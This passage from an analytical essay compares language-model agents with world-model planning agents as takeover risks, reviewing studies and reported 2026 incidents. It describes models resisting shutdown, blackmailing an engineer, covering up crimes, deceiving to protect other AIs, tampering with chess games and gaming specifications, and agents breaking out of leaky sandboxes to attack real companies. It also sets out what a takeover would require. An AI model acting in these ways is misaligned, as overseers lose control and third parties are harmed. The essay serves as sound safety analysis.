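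The CoinRun agent had no explicit world model and did no search. Like Dreamer, it had an actor to choose its moves and a critic to estimate future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest. So the actor had learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

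This is a problem for planning agents, many of which use a critic of this kind to judge imagined futures. A planner that used the CoinRun critic would probably run to the wall and stop there. With a world model, the agent would still have pursued a wrong goal, though a different one.

An agent built without a world model may still learn one in its network. The Sokoban agent whose plans researchers could read and edit also had no separate world model, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that it searched over an implicit one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. In its experiments, researchers recovered such a model from an agent's behaviour, and the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer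 goals. The CoinRun agent had a single simple task, so there is less reason to suspect that it had a hidden planner.

### A survey's measurements and its guesses

Parmar's 2026 survey of world-model risks includes the bold claim that a world model makes an agent better at deception by helping it predict when someone is testing it. In the survey's formula, the agent acts as people want if the probability that it is in a test exceeds some threshold, and otherwise pursues its own goal.

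The survey's experiment instead measured the effect of slightly disturbing a network's first input. Parmar built a small recurrent network with random weights and compared it with a network without memory. After one step, the disturbance was 2.26 times as large in the network with memory. By the fifth step, it was only 0.021 times as large. Over 30 steps, the disturbance barely changed the total reward, from −0.5056 to −0.5065.

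The same ratio was 0.026 after one step in a test version of Dreamer that was given dummy images as input. None of these networks had a goal to hide, so the experiment provides evidence only about how far the effects of a corrupted camera image might spread through a planner's predictions, and that evidence is preliminary.

The survey says its deception scenario "is not a hypothetical" and cites *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models. One model played a lobbyist who proposed changes to a bill to benefit a company, and another tried to spot the hidden beneficiary. Verbal feedback raised the lobbyist's rate of deception by up to 40 percentage points. This is worrying for language agents, but it is hardly evidence about agents that plan over learned models. The survey later acknowledges that nobody has directly demonstrated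 deceptive alignment or goal misgeneralisation in frontier world models.

The direct evidence on planning agents consists of cases where agents exploited flaws in their learned models, as in the Doom experiment, a few safety tests in simulation, such as SafeDreamer's, and demonstrations that didn't test safety. There is almost no direct evidence about how a capable planner would respond to someone trying to switch it off.

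### Telling a language model to stop

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether language models resist being shut down. The best-known experiment is by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, and is described in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

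Thorstad (2026) reviews the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

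Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers would want the reverse, since they generally mean the system prompt to carry more authority. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time even when explicitly instructed not to.

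The evidence is mostly against the idea that the models want to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the team told models that their operators would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model protecting its own existence should have resisted more after being told that.

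However, the agent in the off-switch example also had no goal of surviving, only of collecting more reward. A language model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems is doing much the same on a tiny scale. But one clear sentence stopped most of the language models from doing this, whereas the planner would need a different objective.

Thorstad is also cautious because the test was a single task in which nobody would have come to harm, and because most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He thinks the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. These points are fair, though his objection about the lack of harm faces the same testing problem that Cohen raised for planning agents.

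A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), addresses the complaint about a single task. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop and recorded what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real programming sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the real sessions.

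On Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest rate, the researchers also tried unsigned requests, as well as fake requests hidden in files the agent read. An agent should ignore the fake ones.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
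| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anyone. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests and nearly all the fake ones, but it always complied on this benchmark when it could check signatures. Some apparent resistance is therefore probably doubt about who is asking. It's hard to be sure, because in 77% of the failures without signatures the model kept working without refusing.

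Doubt about whether a request was genuine can't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures in the real programming sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues point out that such explanations don't establish why a model carried on.

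Even at a rate of 1.4%, about 140 of every 10,000 agents a company told to stop would keep working, and staff would have to end those programs themselves. That would be a nuisance if the agents were just trying to finish their code, but the tests don't show whether any would try to prevent a second attempt to stop them.

### Blackmail and cover-ups

In 2025, Anthropic tested what models do when their goals conflict with their employer's. In the original scenario, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new system and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

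Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, giving them harmless business goals and letting them send emails without approval. According to the highlights reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic reported a blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4 in one version of the test.

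The scenario left the model few other options, and an affair that comes to light just before a deadline resembles the plot of a thriller. A model that has learned from human text might continue the story in the same way. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The difference is reassuring if the model was treating an obvious fiction as fiction, but alarming if it behaves well mainly when it detects signs that it is being observed.

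Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, according to its text as it appears in a survey in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) argues that tests like these mostly examine whether an AI will turn against a company. It instead tests cases where the company's interests conflict with the law, and reports a gap in the models' training. Its subtitle says that agents "explicitly cover up fraud and violent crime". This is closer to misuse than to takeover, because the agents are too obedient rather than too independent. It still counts against the hope that human norms in the training text will restrain a model whatever its instructions.

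Other researchers have tested whether models protect each other. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes work at two Californian universities in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to stop other AI systems from being shut down, without being told to. If the result holds up, it matters for plans that rely on one AI to guard another, because the guard might protect the other AI even without the bribe that Cohen worried a powerful agent could offer.

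### Two ways to win at chess

Chess allows a more direct comparison, because both kinds of system have played it. AlphaZero and MuZero have never cheated, since they can only make legal moves. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

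Language models could tamper with the game only because they could do more than submit legal moves, so their tampering doesn't show that they are less honest than planners. If MuZero could edit the stored position, practise doing so, and still be rewarded for wins, its world model would learn that certain edits lead to victory and its search would choose them. Nobody would call that dishonest, and it would happen more reliably than it does with language models, because MuZero has no representation of what people mean by winning a game of chess.

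Language models with identical access can still behave quite differently, depending partly on how developers trained them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several models in the same environments and found the most gaming in Grok 4 and the least in Claude models. Reinforcement training for reasoning substantially increased gaming, in line with the experiments on cheating at coding tasks. Telling a model not to exploit its environment, or giving it a way to report that it couldn't do the task, substantially reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

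### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and a week after the attack ended.

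At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The UK AI Security Institute has since studied similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, running without some of its usual safeguards, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

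None of these events was a takeover, because people regained control. All of them involved language agents, so any planning probably happened in written reasoning or inside the network, not in a search over a separate world model.

According to METR, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Cohen predicted that an advanced reward-maximising agent would investigate the source of its reward and then interfere with it. The OpenAI agents' behaviour looks a lot like the first step, although Cohen's argument is about agents built to plan over long periods. However, an evaluation's scorer isn't necessarily a source of reward, and investigating one falls far short of taking permanent control over people.

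### Leaky sandboxes or bad tendencies?

LeCun blames the people who ran the tests. In an October interview with Fortune, summarised in *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), he said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and called them "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". (A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software that might do damage.) He added that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

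He is clearly right about part of this. With a sound sandbox, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face whatever their tendencies. Anthropic likewise described its evaluations as misconfigured. The OpenAI agents were also in a hacking test, and an agent told to break into computers is more likely to break into the wrong one than an agent booking a flight.

But "exactly what they've been asked to do" goes too far. OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to attack another company or to set up their own message board. A leaky sandbox lets an agent out without giving it a reason to leave. About 500 of the 1,200 agents also didn't join the attack, so the leak didn't determine what each agent did. (Some of the 500 may never have seen the relevant messages, so this isn't proof of restraint.)

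The British simulation is better evidence on this point, because both models faced the same test and nothing reached the real world. Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. It may have had a stronger tendency to attack, greater skill, or both, since failed attempts don't count as completed attacks. This result and the differences between models in the shutdown and specification-gaming tests make it hard to believe that the models' own tendencies played no part.

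The two readings are also more compatible than they seem, because LeCun is talking about what METR calls opportunity and his critics about what it calls motive, and an incident needs both. An agent that stays within bounds only while its sandbox works already fails LeCun's own standard of safety by design. His planners would also need good sandboxes, at least until someone shows that the planners' guardrails work outside a simulator.

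### Too few chances to compare

Language agents have been involved in far more incidents than planning agents, but they have also had so many more chances to do harm that the count is nearly worthless as a comparison. Companies run them in huge numbers and give them passwords, email accounts and control of computers. A planner that has only a game controller lacks the access it would need to blackmail someone.

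Suppose language agents with computer access have run 10 million sessions and caused 10 serious incidents, or one per million. Suppose also that planning agents with similar access have run 1,000 sessions and caused none. If planning agents were 100 times as dangerous per session, we would expect 0.1 incidents in those 1,000 sessions and have about a 90% chance of seeing none. The real number of sessions run by planning agents with that kind of access may be even lower.

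The systems also differ in scale. The language models in these incidents were among the most capable systems anyone had built, while the Doom controller had 1,088 adjustable parameters. Researchers have also looked much harder for bad behaviour in language models, partly because it is easy to do. They can test a language model's response to shutdown by inserting a single sentence into a recording. Dreamer can't be tested this way because it would first have to learn from experience what an off switch does.

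A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same simulated office, the same goal, similar amounts of training and an off switch whose effect both could predict. Today's planners would probably pass because they couldn't do the office work, so we would learn very little from that result about planners that could.

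## Which kind is closer to the abilities a takeover would need?

Language agents are much closer than planning agents to having the abilities a takeover would need. To gain lasting power over people, an AI would probably have to carry out long projects on its own, understand people and institutions, break into computers and persuade people to help it. It would also have to keep learning as it acted, because people would change their defences once they noticed what it was doing.

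| Ability | Language agents | Planning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects without help | Software tasks that take a skilled person about two working days | Minutes of play in a video game; short jobs with robot arms |
| Understanding people and institutions | Broad, learned from human text | Almost none shown |
| Breaking into computers | Real break-ins in 2026 | None shown |
| Persuasion | Better than expert humans in one 2026 preprint | None shown |
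| Learning on the job | Mostly by keeping notes | Part of the design, but shown only in narrow settings |

### Long projects

METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete by itself half the time. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Later models reached about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) and at least 16 hours (an early Claude Mythos Preview). The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated that the horizon doubles about every four months.

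METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a takeover, since one failure could alert everybody. Suppose a model with a horizon of $h$ hours is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is then

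$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour project 18% of the time and a 160-hour project 0.1% of the time. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. After three more doublings of the horizon, which would take a year at the recent rate, it would complete the 160-hour project 42% of the time. These figures assume a constant failure rate, but real failures are less regular because an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it.

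The longest projects by planning agents are probably in Minecraft. Dreamer learned to collect diamonds by playing the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to do so from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 first imitated the recorded players and then practised inside its world model. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, or about 17 minutes of play, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.

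Predicting well doesn't guarantee planning well. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes a small planner for Super Mario Bros, based on LeCun's approach. It predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. When Bai moved the goal further into the level, Mario could not reliably get over the first major obstacle. This was one developer's project, so a well-funded laboratory could presumably do better.

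### People and passwords

Language models learn about people from the enormous amount of text people have written, and this seems to have made them persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

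Persuading an engineer to hand over control of a power station is much harder than persuading a stranger to give to charity, but an AI can ask many engineers. If 1 in 1,000 would agree, an AI that approached 3,000 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, though the nearly 3,000 who refused would have a reason to call the police.

Planning agents have shown nothing comparable. Kahn (2026) notes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that AlphaStar, a DeepMind system trained partly by reinforcement learning, could beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. It had to outwit people, but only at moving units around a map. World models that learn from video have a similar gap, because a video of a meeting shows who moved and when, but often not who has the authority to sign a contract.

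Language models lead by just as much at breaking into computers. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities. Astra also needed skill to carry out the attacks that nobody had asked for in the British simulation, whatever those attacks show about its tendencies.

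The world model closest to the abilities a takeover would need may be one from Induction Labs that simulates a computer terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the model learned from experience gathered by an AI as it explored, without human demonstrations at that stage. By the company's own account, it simulated terminals better than GPT-5.6 Sol did on a held-out test. A planner that could predict the effect of every command could search for a way into a computer. But Induction Labs measured how good the predictions were, which is far from showing that a planner could use them to break in.

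### Learning from a river

Planning agents should be better at learning on the job, because many are designed to keep learning from experience, whereas language agents mostly just add to their notes.

New work lets a world model adapt without retraining. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a preprint by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, using the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The model predicts where the boat will be after steering left, but the boat ends up two metres further downstream. To work out where the boat would have been after steering right, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right.

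This works over short periods because the boat's movement in a time $\Delta t$ is roughly

$$\Delta x \approx a\,\Delta t + c\,\Delta t + k\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the effect of steering, $c$ the effect of the current and $k$ the effect of the two on each other. Halving the time halves the first two terms but quarters the third, so over a short enough step the system can ignore it. The method is clever, but estimating one current is a very small part of learning how to run a shipping company.

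Odyssey, a Californian company, makes broader claims for its Odyssey-3 world model, according to Inc. Russia. The company says robot arms using the model learned from a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations included no such failures. It also says a controller trained on about two hours of one video game could play another without further training. The model's best score on a physics test, 66.1, came from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight videos for each task. The test's rules require four runs, and the model averaged 63.4 over four runs without the selection method.

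### What the companies have announced

Investors have put a lot of money into alternatives to language models. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Kahn reports that Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Silver wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and has hired several people who built AlphaStar. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company has also arranged the computing power to train what it calls "superlearners".

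Neither company seems to have shown a general agent yet. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of AMI Labs, said on a recent panel that the company was still doing research, and it has no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. It has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla, though. Ineffable's public news has been about money, staff and computers. Its system might not be a planning agent in the sense used here, since reinforcement learning doesn't require a world model.

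The label "world model" can mislead in the other direction too. World Labs' Marble generates scenes people can explore, but it has no goal and chooses no actions. Runway, a video-generation company, presented Praxis-1, an openly available model that controls robots, on 30 September. In *Runway*, an essay he co-wrote, the company's co-chief executive Germanidis says the model learns mostly from video because robot data are scarce. Robots built this way could become useful long before they understood anything about governments.

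### Is text too poor a source?

LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His usual argument is that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received 115 trillion bytes through sight. That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

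Counting bytes is a crude way to compare vision with text, though. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth grow up to understand the world well. Text is also richest in the subjects that matter most for a takeover, such as what a central bank does, which a toddler can't learn just by seeing a lot. LeCun's argument is better evidence that language models will be bad at physical work such as plumbing than that they will be bad at politics or hacking.

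### The missing linear algebra

Byrnes has a different reason to expect language models to fall short. The language models he imagined inventing new sciences in a sealed box could try to keep all their discoveries in their context windows, the text a model can read at one time. Byrnes thinks this would fail, and he uses a smaller experiment to explain why in the discussion of his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*.

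Byrnes predicts that a language model would fail the following test. Developers would train it on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. The model would have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication before it could understand eigenvectors, and its fixed number of layers limits how many of these steps it can take before it outputs a token.

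The model could write notes, but it would read them with the same weights as before. Byrnes thinks notes about eigenvectors would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook was. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in September may be obvious by November. Byrnes compares the model to a series of capable adults from before linear algebra existed, each of whom works for an hour, leaves notes and is replaced. He thinks they would never invent linear algebra, because an hour isn't long enough to absorb the notes.

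One commenter replied that the model could write itself a clear explanation of each new concept and then build on it. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could get a model from no linear algebra to eigenvectors in a single pass. The commenter still thought such a text might exist. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one failed. Another commenter asked what would happen if the first layer could read what the last layer had computed for the previous token. That would relax the limit on steps, and so would the looped transformers that Fortune reported in Astra. So Byrnes may have found a limit of today's networks that engineers can remove.

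A model could also learn by changing its weights. A third commenter pointed to a method from the company Sakana that turns a document into a small weight update almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, and he thinks any process that kept updating a language model for long enough would have to make it ruthless. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so all of this remains a prediction.

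### The results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

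The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one is more interesting as a test of Byrnes's argument, because managing the context better raised the score a lot without changing the weights. But the rules of a small game are much easier to hold in a context window than linear algebra is. The result also matters for Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, because Cohen assumed an agent that could quickly work out what earns points in a new game, and language agents now seem to have much of that ability.

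Mathematics is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 of them, then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hasn't released. The Next Web reports that many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had very little time to read them.

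If even a modest share of these results hold up, language models can do more than repeat known mathematics. But someone can prove a new theorem using existing concepts, and Byrnes's claim is about inventing concepts and building more concepts on them. He said in March that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not yet produced useful new concepts.

Byrnes had already changed how he describes the limit. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau". Chess programs haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now says only that language models will never match a human brain in some respects. When Liron mentioned that METR's figures had reached 14 hours, Byrnes said he had never had a firm prediction, but supposed he would have been surprised.

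Byrnes thinks people read too much into the models' success at programming, because companies spend billions of dollars on specialised data and training tasks, much of it for code. He explains their success at Olympiad mathematics in a similar way. The problems are supposed to be original, but tens of thousands have been published and there are only so many techniques for solving them.

Liron objected that similarity to the training data explains too much, since every proof in mathematics uses the same few rules of inference. This is fair, because almost any success can look similar to something in so much data. But Byrnes suggested a test that would need fairly few resources. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would be better at using it than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

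### Would a takeover need new ideas?

Even if Byrnes is right about the limit, it might not prevent a takeover. Generals have staged coups with much the same methods for centuries, and hackers often get in through known flaws that nobody fixed. When Liron pressed him on whether a takeover would require the missing ability, Byrnes leaned towards yes, then added, "Maybe I should just say I don't know."

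He was more confident that language models couldn't wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. A takeover doesn't require that, because the AI could leave people to run the farms and power stations and threaten them if they disobeyed. It would then need much less practical knowledge of its own.

Staying in power would be harder than gaining it. People would spend months looking for new ways to resist, and an AI with fixed weights would have to respond to each one using what it already knew and its notes. Byrnes's example of learning on the job is packing groceries, where people get a feel for what fits where by doing it often. Running a country takes thousands of skills like that, many of which aren't written down. Language models may therefore be closer to seizing power briefly than to keeping it, unless they can also retrain themselves.

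### How the ranking could reverse

A system that rarely tries to take control can still be the larger risk if it is much more capable and has many more chances. Roughly,

$$\text{expected takeovers} \approx \text{chances} \times P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds if it tries})$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| System | Chances | Tries | Succeeds if it tries | Expected takeovers |
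|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language agents today | 10 million | 0.01% | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| Planning agents today | 100 | 10% | 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 |
| General planning agents | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |

In this example, today's language agents are 100,000 times as dangerous overall as planning agents, although planning agents are 1,000 times as likely to attempt a takeover. If planning agents became general enough to succeed 1% of the time, they would be 100 times as dangerous as today's language agents, even if nobody deployed more of them.

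LeCun wants to build general planners. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he argues that pursuing only their goals makes them safer. He says that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", but this also describes the agent that disabled its off switch.

The poor results of today's planners offer little reassurance if Byrnes is right. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which started from nothing and had to work up to the level of a skilled human, but then needed little extra work to go far beyond it. Language models learn a lot of human knowledge early by imitation, so they become useful long before they could become superhuman. A planner that learned from scratch might look useless for most of its development. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but that a new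 kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years.

This makes Byrnes's view hard to check, because we would see weak planners whether he was right or wrong. Dreamer 4 rarely gets diamonds and Bai's Mario gets stuck, but these results are equally consistent with a breakthrough next year and with no breakthrough at all. A planner that did ordinary office work better than language models would be a much clearer warning. However, Byrnes expects the first dangerous system to appear while its developers are still testing it, before anyone uses it for office work.

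## Which kind could improve itself faster?

Language models are already speeding up the research that produces their successors. Planning agents have improved more dramatically by themselves, but only at games. An AI can improve by learning from its own experience, as a chess program does by playing against itself, or by rewriting the software that trains or runs it. AI systems can also do enough research to speed up the whole field, which improves the next generation of AI rather than the systems doing the work.

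### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, started with the rules of a game and a network that knew nothing about playing it. Like MuZero, it chooses moves by tree search, guided by the network's probability $p$ for each move and its estimate $v$ of the game's result. The share of the search's visits that each move gets, $\pi$, is usually a better guide than $p$ because the search has looked ahead. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

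$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. (The full version also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The network therefore learns to predict both the result and the search's choice of move.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins and uses 480 of its 800 visits on it. Training then raises the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. When a similar position comes up, the search looks at the sacrifice early and has more visits left for the moves that follow, so it may find something else the network had missed. The cycle continues as long as the search finds better moves than the network proposes.

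The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warns, in the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*, that a single training run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He looked at a run of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000. A player rated 1,600 points lower would expect to win about 1 game in 10,000. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

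AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess specify exactly what each move does, and a score that nobody could dispute. If the simulator had let rooks move diagonally, AlphaZero would have learned to play the wrong game very well. Losing games also did no harm. An AI that learned to run companies this way would need a simulator of customers and competitors, or it would have to practice on real companies and bankrupt many of them.

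David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning to the real world. Their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience* proposes agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate or exam results. For a user who wanted to get fitter, a network would choose which measurements to reward and change them if the user was unhappy. Learning this way could take an agent beyond what people already know, but it brings back the problem of specification gaming, because an agent rewarded for lowering a user's heart rate could do it with a sedative instead of exercise.

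Silver and Sutton point out that the real world would slow such agents down, because things like drug trials take a long time. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A fitness agent that got one result per day would need about 120,000 years to get that many results. But a million copies that pooled their experience would need only 44 days, so a company with many users could avoid much of this delay.

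### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes expects a planning agent to go from unimpressive to superintelligent quickly even if it does nothing to improve its own design. His first premise is that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. He thinks the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated many times, and the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a rather small genome. Humans invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design.

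Byrnes also expects this algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. At a price one commenter gave in 2025, that much computation would cost around $13,000. He thinks a training run might take a couple of weeks on ten or so data-centre chips.

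The next premise is that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence takes very little work. Byrnes estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says the forecast *AI 2027* implies millions. If an AI has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, he thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from becoming useful. After that, developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and let copies share what they learn.

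Byrnes uses a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied to improving the AI}}{\text{difficulty of improving it}}$$

People who expect language models to take off imagine the research effort growing enormously as AIs join in. Byrnes expects the research to become easier once somebody finds the right algorithm, so a small team would be enough. An AI that could do excellent AI research would speed up progress further, but he thinks the dangerous part would already be over by then.

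Greenblatt disputes most of this. He expects a bad version of the new algorithm to come before a good one, and to run on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Language models also have a fairly simple core, which he thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, but they took years of work. He also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation of human data, which would make it useful earlier and make its progress smoother.

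Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. When Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she learns more by asking what he means than by repeating it. Go provides some evidence for both sides. The original AlphaGo started by imitating human players and became strong enough to beat champions, so people had a warning before AlphaGo Zero arrived. But AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games, was stronger.

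Another commenter argued that evolution keeps only changes that help straight away. If the brain's algorithm has 20 important parts, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with half of them should be useful too. Someone else replied that engineers might copy the parts in a different order, and that a steam engine built from copied pieces may not run until the last one is in place. A further objection was that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which at one byte each would fill the memory of roughly 3,000 gaming graphics cards, though a synapse may not correspond to a parameter.

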